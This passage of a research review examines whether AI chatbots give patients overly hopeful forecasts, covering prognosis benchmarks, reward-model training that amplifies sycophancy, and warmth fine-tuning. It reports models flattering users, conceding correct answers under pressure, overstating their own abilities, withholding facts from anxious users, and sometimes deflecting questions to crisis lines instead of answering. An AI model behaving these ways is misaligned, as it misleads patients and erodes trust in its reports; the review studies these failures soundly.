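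Cho and Koshiyama also report each half of the score for six models, as a distance from 50. Adding 50 back gives the average answers, which are more informative than Skew.

| Model | Average chance of good outcome | Average chance of bad outcome | Good minus bad | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +1.5 | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | −1.3 | +9.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | −6.6 | +6.1 |
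| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +2.6 | +5.0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | −7.5 | +3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −5.5 | −7.7 |

Five of the six models are labelled "optimistic", but three of those five rated bad outcomes as more likely than good ones. The paper defines classical optimism as a good-side average above 50 and a bad-side average below 50, and none of the six fits that definition. Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1 fit its definition of pessimism. Sonnet, the only model labelled "pessimistic", favoured bad outcomes slightly less than either of them. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge part of this mismatch, writing that GPT-5.4-mini scores high because it inflates both answers, not because of directional optimism.

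Even the column of differences can't show whether a model is too hopeful, because nobody knows the true odds in the scenarios. If most people abandon a new exercise routine within months, a model that predicts this is right. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge that Skew measures internal consistency, but they describe Sonnet's estimates of bad outcomes as near-accurate because those estimates average close to 50.

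The data do suggest that a model's forecast depends on which outcome the question names. GPT-5.4-mini gave the good outcome a 57 per cent chance on average when asked about it directly, but its answers about the bad outcome implied only a 44 per cent chance of the good one. If the same happens with illness, a patient who asks "What are my chances of surviving this?" will get a more hopeful answer than one who asks "What are my chances of dying?" That would be a fault in a source of medical advice, but not a general lean towards optimism, because it would make some patients too hopeful and others too pessimistic.

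The findings about post-training need to be reinterpreted in the same way. The Qwen3-14B base model's two answers added up to about 116 before post-training and almost exactly 100 after it, so the model became more consistent. The smallest Llama model's total rose from about 66 to about 107, which is also closer to 100, although the paper counts the change as a large shift towards optimism. Other Llama models moved further from 100. Post-training clearly changed how the answers fit together, but we can't tell from these totals whether it made the forecasts more hopeful.

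In a smaller pilot, the researchers asked seven models to rate how strongly they would recommend an action and how strongly they would recommend the alternative. Six of the seven got negative scores, which the researchers interpreted as caution. Llama 3.3-70B scored about −70, which means its two ratings, each out of 100, added up to about 30. It rated both options low, and the score doesn't show which it rated higher. There seems to be no published reply to the paper, or revision of it, that addresses these problems.

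### Survival estimates checked against deaths

Forecasts can be checked against recorded outcomes. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues, September 2026) is the closest test to a patient's question. It gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol written descriptions of people with lung, breast, colorectal, pancreatic or prostate cancer. About 5,000 of the test patients came from MSK-CHORD, a public research dataset, and about 18,000 from Providence, a network of 51 hospitals and many clinics in seven American states. The Providence records are private, so the model can't have memorised them.

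A typical description gave the patient's age, the stage of the cancer, where it had spread, any earlier treatment and the mutations in the tumour. GPT-5.6-Sol estimated the chance that the patient would still be alive at six-month intervals over the next ten years, and the researchers calculated an expected survival time from these estimates. They compared the results with those of random survival forests, which are statistical models that combine many decision trees. They had trained a separate forest for each cancer in each cohort, whereas GPT-5.6-Sol had no special training for the task.

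The language model's average error was close to the forests'. For lung cancer in MSK-CHORD, it was 2.35 years, against 2.16 for the forest. The model's error was smaller than the forest's for prostate cancer in the same cohort (5.52 years against 6.58) and larger for colorectal cancer in Providence (7.71 against 6.54).

The specialised model was itself far off, so matching it is a modest achievement. The lung cancer patients in MSK-CHORD had a mean recorded survival of 2.5 years, and the typical error was almost as long. The error figures are also uncertain, because about half of those patients were still alive when the records ended and the researchers had to estimate when they would die.

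GPT-5.6-Sol was weaker at telling which patients were at greater risk, as measured by the concordance index. This is roughly the share of pairs of patients in which the model correctly picks the one who dies first, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. In MSK-CHORD, the model scored 0.72 for lung cancer, compared with 0.76 for the forest, and 0.75 for prostate cancer, compared with 0.82. It trailed the forests for every cancer in both cohorts. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues call its ranking poor, which seems harsh for lung cancer, where it was well above chance and not far behind the forest. Still, a forecaster can get a respectable average error without ranking patients well, by giving everyone roughly the typical figure for their disease.

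The model's probabilities were also badly calibrated, failing a statistical test of calibration for all five cancers in both cohorts, while the forests passed in six of the ten cases. (According to the paper's discussion, the language model passed for two cancers in Providence, but the results table shows that it failed.) With so many patients, a model can fail such a test because of fairly small errors, so the direction of the errors matters more here.

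At longer horizons, the language model mostly underestimated survival. Its average survival curve stayed close to the real one for about three years in MSK-CHORD and five years in Providence, then tended to fall below it for nearly all the cancers in both cohorts. For breast cancer in Providence and prostate cancer in MSK-CHORD, the forests consistently overestimated survival, while the language model consistently underestimated it. One possible reason for the language model's underestimates is that published survival figures describe people who began treatment many years ago, before some current drugs existed, but the study didn't test this.

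This looks like the opposite of what Christakis and Lamont found in Chicago, but their hospice patients were much closer to death. GPT-5.6-Sol's first estimate was for six months ahead, which is too coarse to show whether it would predict months for a patient with only weeks to live. A model could underestimate the chance of living ten years with prostate cancer and still overestimate how long a dying patient has left.

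The study asked the model for a forecast without simulating a conversation with a patient. The prompt assigned the model the role of an expert oncologist, specified that accuracy was the only important factor, and included a tidy summary of the case. Nobody told the model that they were frightened or asked whether it was sure. A chatbot that gives a slightly gloomy estimate under these conditions might still give a hopeful answer to the patient.

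A model's pessimism can also be mistaken for better judgement. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, a language model and intensive care specialists judged which patients would develop a dangerous complication after a burst aneurysm in the brain. The model was less likely than the specialists to give a "low risk" rating to patients who went on to develop the complication, but also to patients who stayed well, so it was more cautious rather than better at telling the two groups apart. Forecasts can also depend on the prompt. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* reports that predictions of death in intensive care after another kind of brain bleed varied substantially with the prompting strategy. A lean that appears with one prompt may therefore shrink or reverse with another.

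### Trials, startups and lawsuits

We have good reason to expect models to overrate medical treatments, because they learn from journals, which publish successes more readily than failures. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes to test this by giving models the starting details of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and asking how likely each was to succeed. The paper predicts that models will overestimate the chances of the trials that failed. Such a result would need careful interpretation, because any uncertain forecaster looks too hopeful when judged only on failures.

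Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, ran a related test in October 2026. Four current models estimated the chance that each of 675 Phase 3 cancer trials would be completed. Phase 3 trials are the large studies that usually come last before a drug's approval. About 75 per cent of the 675 trials were completed, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 66 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 71 per cent for GPT-5.5. All four averages were too pessimistic, by 4 to 10 points.

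This result doesn't settle whether models overrate treatments, because a trial can finish and show that the drug doesn't work. In Fezzi's full dataset, only 16 per cent of the trials that stopped early had lack of benefit as the stated reason. Problems recruiting patients were a more common reason.

The models had also memorised many of the trials. When Fezzi showed them a trial's design without its name, they returned the exact eight-digit registration number for 43 to 69 per cent of the trials, which they could not have guessed. The outcomes they recalled were skewed towards failure. Between 30 and 53 per cent of the trials that a model recalled as stopped had in fact finished, which may explain some of the pessimism in the forecasts.

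To reduce the models' reliance on memorized outcomes, Fezzi also tested them on 136 trials that the registry listed as finished or stopped only after GPT-5.5's training data ended. Claude Opus 5.5's score for ranking trials fell from 0.90 to 0.72, and GPT-5.5's fell from 0.84 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. The pessimistic averages come from the older set, so they may not hold for trials whose outcomes are not in any model's training data.

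Models' business forecasts look even more pessimistic. Qu (2026), in *From Ideas to Actions*, gave a language model the names, founding dates, categories and one-line descriptions of 396 technology startups, and asked which ideas it would recommend. The model recommended eight, and seven of those succeeded, meaning that they reached a late funding round, were sold or went public. Another 89 companies that the model did not recommend also succeeded.

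Most of this apparent pessimism could come from the design of the test. Qu deliberately included many successes, so 24 per cent of the companies in the sample succeeded, compared with about 9 per cent of those with a clear outcome in the larger pool. A model using the larger pool's success rate would have rejected nearly all of the sample. The test also asked for recommendations rather than probabilities, and a careful adviser might refuse to recommend an idea with a 40 per cent chance of success. Qu's full system, which added market research and a fixed decision rule, recommended 99 of the same companies, 62 of them correctly, but Qu had tuned the cut-off for a recommendation on half of the sample.

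The success rate also depends on the definition of success. *VCBench* (2025), a test built from 9,000 founders' profiles, counts a company as successful only if it raised more than $500 million or reached a sale or stock market listing that met its criteria. Nine per cent did. A forecaster who gave every startup a 15 per cent chance would be too pessimistic on Qu's sample and too optimistic on this one.

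Chen, Green and colleagues (2024), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models were too optimistic about shares, predicting higher returns than the shares had earned in the past or went on to earn. The models gave too much weight to recent performance, as people do. But they were too pessimistic about extreme outcomes. The models in that study are now more than two years old.

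In a lawsuit, a good outcome for the claimant is a bad one for the defendant, so a forecast is hopeful only from one side's point of view. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) reports forecasts of whether a case would end in a win, a loss or a settlement. The forecasts were right for about 60 per cent of court documents, compared with 45 per cent for always choosing the most common outcome. When the forecasting model put a win or a loss above 90 per cent, it was nearly always right, but it gave a probability that high for only one document in twenty. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) found that combining a language model with a standard method for updating odds ruined the calibration of legal forecasts, and that adjusting a single number restored it. To look for optimism bias, researchers would have to tell a model which side it was advising and check whether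 its errors favoured that side.

High accuracy on general forecasting questions doesn't rule out a lean towards good outcomes either. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on a test called ForecastBench. *The copier line*, which examines that claim, notes that one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices the testers had shown it. If a model copies the market, its forecasts will be about as optimistic as those of the people betting in it, so we can learn little from its score about any lean of its own.

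### Forecasts about a model's own results

Models' forecasts of their own performance have been more consistently optimistic. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) gave models a series of tasks and showed them their results so far. The models failed half the tasks but kept predicting success rates above 50 per cent. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, asked five older models how likely their answers to reasoning problems were to be correct. The models overestimated by between 20 and 60 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for people answering a sample of the same questions. Such overconfidence differs from optimism about a patient, because a model could be just as overconfident in predicting that she will die.

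An experiment from 2024 tested something closer to optimism, the way a model responds to good and bad news. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, had Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, play slot machines in imaginary casinos. On each visit it chose between two machines and won either 50 cents or nothing. The researchers then fitted a standard psychological model of learning to its choices:

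new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (result − old estimate)

The researchers estimated a learning rate of 0.87 for results that were better than expected and 0.10 for results that were worse. If the model's estimate of a machine's average payout is 25 cents, a win raises it to about 47 cents, but a loss lowers it only to 22.5 cents. People who played a similar game showed the same bias, though less strongly.

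The lean depended on who had made the choice. When the prompt also revealed what the other machine would have paid, Claude learned more from bad news than from good news about the machine it had not chosen. When someone else had played, it learned equally from good and bad news. Schubert and colleagues then trained small networks from scratch to win as much as possible in such games, and these developed the same habits. The lean may therefore be a sensible strategy for this kind of game, perhaps because it stops a player from abandoning a good machine after a little bad luck. The researchers inferred the learning rates from Claude's choices and never asked it what it expected to win.

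If the pattern holds for newer models and for medicine, a chatbot's forecast could depend on whether it took part in the decision. A model that only estimates a stranger's survival is like someone watching another person play. A model that recommended the treatment is closer to the player, and might give too little weight to a later scan that shows the disease has worsened. However, the experiment used slot machines, which are very different from cancer treatment, and it did not test advice.

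## What training on human approval does to hopeful answers

Preference training could make an assistant's answers too hopeful even if the model can forecast survival accurately. This would happen if raters prefer hopeful answers, the reward model learns this preference, and further training steers the assistant towards answers that score well. Researchers have tested all three conditions for sycophancy, but hardly at all for hope. The best support for the first condition comes from two medical studies, the survey by Weeks and colleagues and the video experiment by Tanco and colleagues, but those patients were rating doctors, and their ratings did not train a model.

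### How a mild preference can grow

Developers commonly turn raters' choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each answer a reward, r, and predicts how often raters will prefer answer A to answer B from the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two answers have equal rewards, raters choose each one half the time. If raters prefer a rosy answer to an honest one 60 to 40, the rosy answer's reward must be higher by the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.405.

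The developer then trains the assistant to earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. The training tries to maximise:

average reward − β × drift

Drift here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much the new probabilities of the answers differ from the old ones. The number β sets the price of drift, so a small β lets the assistant change a lot in pursuit of reward. This problem has an exact solution, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use to study how training spreads a bias (their β is the inverse of this one):

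new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". We multiply each answer's old probability by its factor, then rescale the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose that before this training a model answers a question about survival honestly 70 per cent of the time and gives a rosy answer the other 30 per cent. Raters prefer the rosy answer 60 to 40. If we set the honest answer's reward at zero, the rosy answer's reward is 0.405. With β = 1, the rosy answer's factor is exp(0.405), or 1.5. Its weight becomes 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45, against 0.7 for the honest answer, so the model now gives the rosy answer about 39 per cent of the time. With β = 0.1, the factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and the rosy share rises to about 96 per cent, even though raters chose the honest answer 40 per cent of the time.

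This example illustrates amplification but does not describe a real system. Real assistants choose among many possible answers, reward models make mistakes, and developers usually stop training before it reaches the optimum. The direction of the change depends entirely on which answer the raters prefer. If they preferred the honest answer 60 to 40, training with β = 0.1 would cut the share of rosy answers to less than 1 per cent.

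Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that training makes a behaviour more common when it is over-represented among the answers with high rewards. Training can therefore favour agreeable answers even when honest ones have a higher average reward, because under strong optimisation a few agreeable answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh the rest. They also argue that the effect nearly disappears when the original model is confident of the truth. In the example, that holds only when optimisation is weak. A model that starts with a rosy share of 1 per cent would reach 1.5 per cent with β = 1, but 37 per cent with β = 0.1.

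### What raters prefer

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, for sycophancy. The assistants gave warmer feedback on an argument or poem when the user claimed to like it, and harsher feedback when the user claimed to dislike it. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98 per cent of the time. Those assistants are now obsolete, but the researchers also examined why human ratings might produce such behaviour.

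"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset by 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. It then used these features to predict which answer a rater had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

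Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often the right response. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026) therefore separated apt from inapt agreement in three sets of human ratings: the Anthropic dataset; Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' answers; and Community Alignment, which collects ratings from people in five countries. Many pairs of answers were equally agreeable. Among the rest, the more agreeable answer won about 59 per cent of the time in the first two datasets, close to the 60 per cent in the worked example, and about 52 per cent in Community Alignment.

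These percentages do not isolate a preference for flattery, because the preference for agreeable answers was often strongest when the user had made a valid claim, and an agreeable answer may also be better in other ways. The results for invalid claims depended on the dataset. When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, Chatbot Arena raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. Community Alignment raters preferred the less agreeable answer more often, by 2.3 points.

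Raters' preference for agreeable answers roughly doubled between low-stakes and high-stakes questions in Chatbot Arena but shrank by about three-quarters in the Anthropic dataset, so high stakes did not consistently make raters more careful. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the differences come partly from the instructions and the setting. Visitors to Chatbot Arena may choose whichever answer pleases them, while paid raters told to consider diverse values may judge more critically.

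None of these datasets shows whether raters prefer hopeful forecasts, since agreeing with a despairing patient means giving a gloomy answer. To test the first link directly, researchers would have to show raters two answers about the same patient that differ only in how hopeful they are. Some of the raters should be seriously ill. No such dataset seems to have been published.

### From ratings to the finished assistant

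The second link is what the reward model learns from the ratings. Sharma and colleagues took 266 common misconceptions and compared how the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored persuasive answers that endorsed them and answers that corrected them. It scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. Corrections that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45 per cent of the time.

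The contrast suggests that a reward model can give an honest answer a low score because it is curt rather than because it is unwelcome. An answer that gives a patient only a median survival of eight months might score lower than a rosy one, while an answer that also explains the figure and what it means for her might score higher. Nobody seems to have tested this with prognoses.

When the judge is a language model, it can also pick up a bias from its rubric, the list of what a good answer should do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values that might bias such a judge, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They trained a small Llama model with rubrics that either emphasised or played down each value. After 1,000 training steps, emphasising the values had led to inappropriate agreement about three percentage points more often. This effect is modest, given that the values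 were chosen for their likely bias. Randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

Some developers also ask for optimism explicitly. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked models against their own developers' published rules, including OpenAI's rule that its models should be "rationally optimistic". In one test, a student who had failed an exam asked for encouragement, and GPT-4.1 broke the rule by making unrealistic guarantees. This single example doesn't show how often the model did so. But a judge that rewards optimism and overlooks "rationally" would push an assistant toward the same kind of answer.

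Evidence on the third link, the training of the assistant, is mixed. When Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 answers to each question and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest, two kinds of sycophancy became less common. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly tailored its feedback to users' tastes and repeated their mistakes. It was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed.

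The best-known case in a public product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers to a focus on short-term feedback. A fuller account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

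User approval also helped the update pass OpenAI's checks. The small group of users who tried it before release liked it, and the automated tests looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead with the update. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the release.

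This is the closest we have to a demonstration of the third link in a deployed assistant, but it relies on OpenAI's own early assessment. OpenAI described no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal, so we can't tell how much of the change came from users' ratings. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts and reinforced negative emotions, so a patient convinced that treatment was pointless might have come away gloomier.

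Preference training can't be the only source of sycophancy, since Yao and colleagues found some of it in base models. They traced the tendency to back down when a user objects to post-training, but it appeared even in versions that had supervised fine-tuning and no preference training. Some of those versions' training examples, however, may have come from assistants trained with a reward model. When the objection also named an alternative answer, most post-trained models gave up answers they were confident in almost as readily as answers they were unsure of. A model's confidence in an eight-month estimate may therefore do little to stop it from changing the estimate when a user insists on years.

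Personal details about a user can further increase a trained model's tendency to agree with that user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points.

### Training a model to be warm

A warm manner could make answers less accurate even if no rater rewards false hope. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this experimentally in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (July 2025). In April 2026, *Nature* published a revised version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, with an additional control and slightly different figures.

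The researchers took 1,617 public conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. They had GPT-4o rewrite each reply as if it came from the user's closest and most supportive friend, while preserving every fact. The instructions asked for empathy, validation of the user's feelings, and sincere reassurance and encouragement. The researchers then fine-tuned five models, ranging from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the fine-tuned models sounded warmer. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning, with no reward for approval, so the experiment tests the effect of a warm style rather than the three links.

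Each model and its warm version answered the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The researchers took the medical questions from an exam and reworded them so that the user seemed to be asking about a relative. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its marks against human judgements.

The original models were wrong between 4 and 35 per cent of the time, depending on the test. On average, warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points. The increase was largest for medicine, at 8.6 points, and smallest for general knowledge, at 4.9. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. That is above the average for all four tests, so it presumably describes particular models and conditions.

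The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness made no clear difference. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 12.1 when the user combined a false belief with an emotion, as a frightened patient who has misunderstood her scan might.

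Ibrahim and colleagues then tried to rule out other explanations. Warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, though the smallest model lost 8.6 points on one test. They refused harmful requests about as often, so the training had not simply broken their safeguards. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0. Instructing three of the models to be warm, without retraining them, produced a smaller and less consistent loss of accuracy.

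As the most important control, the researchers rewrote the same conversations in a direct, neutral style and fine-tuned three of the models on them. These "cold" models had error rates between 3 percentage points above and 13 below those of the originals, and consistently lower than those of the warm models. Fine-tuning on these conversations therefore does not necessarily reduce accuracy. But the cold training also made the models concise and direct, which may itself have improved their answers to factual questions and hidden any damage from the fine-tuning.

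The study also counted errors without recording their direction. A warm model that gets a diagnosis wrong could name a milder disease or a more serious one. The results suggest that warmth training can make answers to sad users less accurate, but they don't show whether it would lead a model to give a prognosis of four years instead of eight months.

### A challenge to the warmth result

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026), Shi, Mehreen and colleagues added the control that the original experiment lacked. They rebuilt the training set on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations. They trained three small models on ChatGPT's replies in their original tone, and other copies of the models on warm rewrites of the same replies.

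Training on the unaltered replies often hurt performance at least as much as training on the warm ones. On a multiple-choice medical exam, a model based on DeepSeek-R1 scored 68 per cent before training, 58 per cent after training on the unaltered replies and 59 per cent after training on the warm ones. The other two models lost between two and four points, and for each, the two kinds of training differed by only one point. Shi and colleagues attribute the drops mainly to a mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions.

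Their second experiment partly supports this. They built a smaller training set from material closer to the tests, and trained the models on either warm answers or answers whose tone suited the subject. For example, emotional questions got warm answers, medical questions got professional ones, and users' mistaken claims got firm ones. With this training set, the uniformly warm models stayed within about two points of their original scores on the medical exam and on a test of common misconceptions, which suggests that warmth need not reduce medical accuracy.

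In the same experiment, all three models became less honest after uniformly warm training on one test, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it states without pressure. Their scores fell from 50 to 27 per cent, from 31 to 22 and from 68 to 55. The versions trained with a varied tone all scored higher than the warm versions, although two of the three still fell below their starting point. This experiment had no version with an unaltered tone, so we can't separate the effect of warmth from that of the new training set. In the first experiment, the warm models were more honest than those trained on unaltered replies.

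The two groups also disagree about distressed users. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to the questions and found that honesty under pressure improved, but medical reasoning became less accurate in five of the six models they compared. The original Llama model's score fell from 43 to 29 per cent, partly because it was too cautious rather than too hopeful and sometimes directed people to crisis support instead of answering them.

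Neither study settles the dispute. Shi and colleagues tested only small models in these experiments, and they used multiple-choice versions of tests that Ibrahim and colleagues had run with open questions. Ibrahim and colleagues found the effect in much larger models, but without a neutral comparison. Some of the original loss probably came from fine-tuning in general and some from warmth, in proportions that vary by model.

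### Rewarding accuracy as well as approval

DeVilling (2025) makes a more sweeping case against preference training in *The Polite Liar*. He argues that it makes models indifferent to truth because raters reward fluent, confident answers and mark down admissions of ignorance. His argument is philosophical, and he reports no new data. His claim is too strong, since the raters Sharma and colleagues studied did reward truthful answers. It also concerns confidence rather than optimism.

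Developers can also reward accuracy and caution. OpenAI's account of its methods lists correctness and safety as rewards, along with whether users like the answer. If such rewards outweigh approval, the formula that amplifies rosy answers will amplify careful ones instead. This may help explain why post-training moved the models in OptimismBench in different directions and why GPT-5.6-Sol tended to underestimate long-term survival, though neither study tested the cause.

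In 2026, several research groups proposed ways to reduce sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues would subtract a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with the user, just large enough to keep training from making agreement more common. In the worked example, if the user hopes for the rosy answer, a penalty of 0.405 would cancel that answer's advantage and hold its share at 30 per cent for any value of β. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend changing the data by recruiting a wider range of raters and rebalancing their judgements, so that agreement isn't rewarded most where users need correction.

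Shi and colleagues' varied-tone training also reduced sycophancy, but only slightly: their best model still gave the sycophantic answer about 90 per cent of the time on a forced-choice test. In a preliminary run on one small model, they used reinforcement learning to reward empathy directly. The model became more empathetic, but less honest under pressure and worse at recalling facts. They suggest rewarding empathy and correctness together.

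Even a successful fix for sycophancy could leave an optimism bias in place, because a penalty on agreement does not target forecasts that are too hopeful no matter who asks. The penalty also keeps agreement at its level before preference training, so a model that already agreed too readily would continue to do so.

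## What chatbots say when patients ask about their future

Take again the woman whose cancer has a median survival of eight months. Even if a model forecasts this correctly, its answer can leave her too hopeful if it is vague, omits or buries the bad news, has the wrong tone, or turns to treatment before answering her question. It can also start out clear and then soften as she objects.

### Vague words

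Suppose a patient asks whether she will see her grandson start school in two years. The model puts the chance at 20 per cent and answers, "It's certainly possible." She may take this to mean roughly even odds. But the answer would also be true if the chance were 2 or 70 per cent, so she can't infer the model's estimate from it.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested how well nine models turn probabilities into words. In each trial, the researchers gave a model 100 estimates of an event's probability, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, presented as another prediction system's output. The model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. The researchers varied the probabilities, the spread of the estimates and the setting. Three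 settings involved bad events (a flood, cancer and a severe allergic reaction) and three involved welcome ones (a winning bet, a good restaurant and a sighting of the northern lights).

Each model received a score from 0 to 1 on two measures. The first, consistency, is how often a model chose the same phrase when given the same input again. The second, which the paper terms calibration, is whether a model used stronger phrases for higher probabilities, with a penalty for phrases it never used. Unlike calibration in the usual sense, it checks only the order of the phrases. A model that called a 40 per cent chance "likely" could still score well if it kept "very likely" for higher probabilities.

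OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 1.0 for consistency and 0.96 for calibration on phrases for likelihood. The larger of two Qwen models had the next best calibration score, 0.78, and the researchers judged the remaining models generally miscalibrated. Six of the nine were small open models with four to eight billion parameters, so the average result is weak evidence about the chatbots most patients use.

All the models were much worse at describing how certain a prediction was. None scored above 0.40 for calibration, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37, although its score rose to 0.57 when the researchers measured the spread of the estimates differently. The models used middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" whether or not the estimates agreed closely. A patient who read such a phrase could not tell a forecast based on thousands of similar cases from one based on a handful. Neither score improved when the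 researchers gave the models the summary figures, which left them no arithmetic to do, so the difficulty seems to lie in choosing the words.

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested whether the models' phrases overstated or understated likelihood by comparing them with published reference values, including those of the UN's climate panel, which defines "likely" as a chance of at least 66 per cent. All nine models overstated likelihood on average. GPT-5.4 did so by only one percentage point, and its typical error in either direction was eight points. Most other models had a typical error of between 24 and 41 points.

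Whether overstating a likelihood is optimistic depends on the event. Calling a 40 per cent chance "likely" is too gloomy if the event is cancer and too hopeful if it is seeing the northern lights. The reported errors pool all six settings, so they don't show whether models treated good and bad events differently. Models may overstate the chance of whatever event the question names, as some did with numbers in OptimismBench.

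The models in the test also had to choose from a fixed list. In ordinary conversation, a chatbot can give a number, such as "about one in five", which avoids the problem, or use a phrase such as "it's certainly possible", which isn't in any reference table.

### Selection, order and tone

An answer can be precise and still mislead by what it leaves out. Suppose a drug shrinks tumours in 60 per cent of patients but raises median survival only from eight months to ten. "This drug works in most patients" is a fair summary of how often tumours shrink, but a patient will probably think it describes survival.

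The order of facts in an answer matters even when none are missing. A 600-word reply could open with the patients who are alive after five years, continue with diet, exercise and new trials, and give median survival in its second-to-last sentence. A reviewer with a checklist would find every fact in place, but a tired and frightened reader might stop at the trials and never see the median.

Tone can affect how seriously a reader takes a number. A patient who reads "The median is eight months, but statistics have never met you" gets the right figure, followed by a reason to ignore it. The second half is partly true, since a median doesn't determine how long any one patient will live, but that applies equally to patients who die in the first month.

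*How Claude 4.5 Haiku Adapts Medical Facts Based on User Personas*, Aiersilan's project for a university course in spring 2026, tested for changes of this kind. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, answered four questions about chest X-ray findings for 11 imagined users. They included novices, informed laypeople, experts and parents, in calm, anxious and sometimes demanding versions. Another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then graded the 264 answers, estimating how many of the key facts each one covered and whether it withheld information.

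Aiersilan concludes that a user's emotional state affects the facts in an answer far more than expertise does. Consistent with this, answers to anxious novices covered 81 per cent of the key facts, against 87 per cent for calm novices and 96 per cent for demanding ones. The grader found that the model had withheld information in 42 per cent of answers to anxious novices and 12.5 per cent of those to calm ones.

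The model covered 76 per cent of the key facts and withheld information 58 per cent of the time for both anxious and calm parents. These were the worst scores in the study, so being a parent seems to have mattered more than being anxious. Anxious experts got slightly more of the facts than calm ones. Some of the differences may also have been medically appropriate. The model told a calm parent that most lung masses in children are not cancer, and told a calm novice that lung cancer was the most concerning possibility. Lung cancer is very rare in children, so a parent asking about a child should get a different answer.

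Anxiety had a more consistent effect on hedging. Answers to anxious novices, laypeople and experts contained more than twice as many hedging words as answers to calm ones, though the difference was small for parents. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite a related finding by Jackson and others that models were less likely to explain a probability when the scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious. If both results hold up, chatbots may be least likely to give clear answers to the patients who most need them.

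In Aiersilan, two answers about an enlarged heart differed in tone, but each covered 80 per cent of the key facts. The answer to the anxious novice acknowledged the worry and compared the finding to a warning light on a car's dashboard, while the answer to the calm novice bluntly listed the serious causes. An anxious reader might well take in more from the gentler answer.

These results are preliminary. Each imagined user received only 24 answers from one model, no human checked the grading, and the questions were about what an X-ray finding means rather than how long someone will live.

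### A quick turn to treatment

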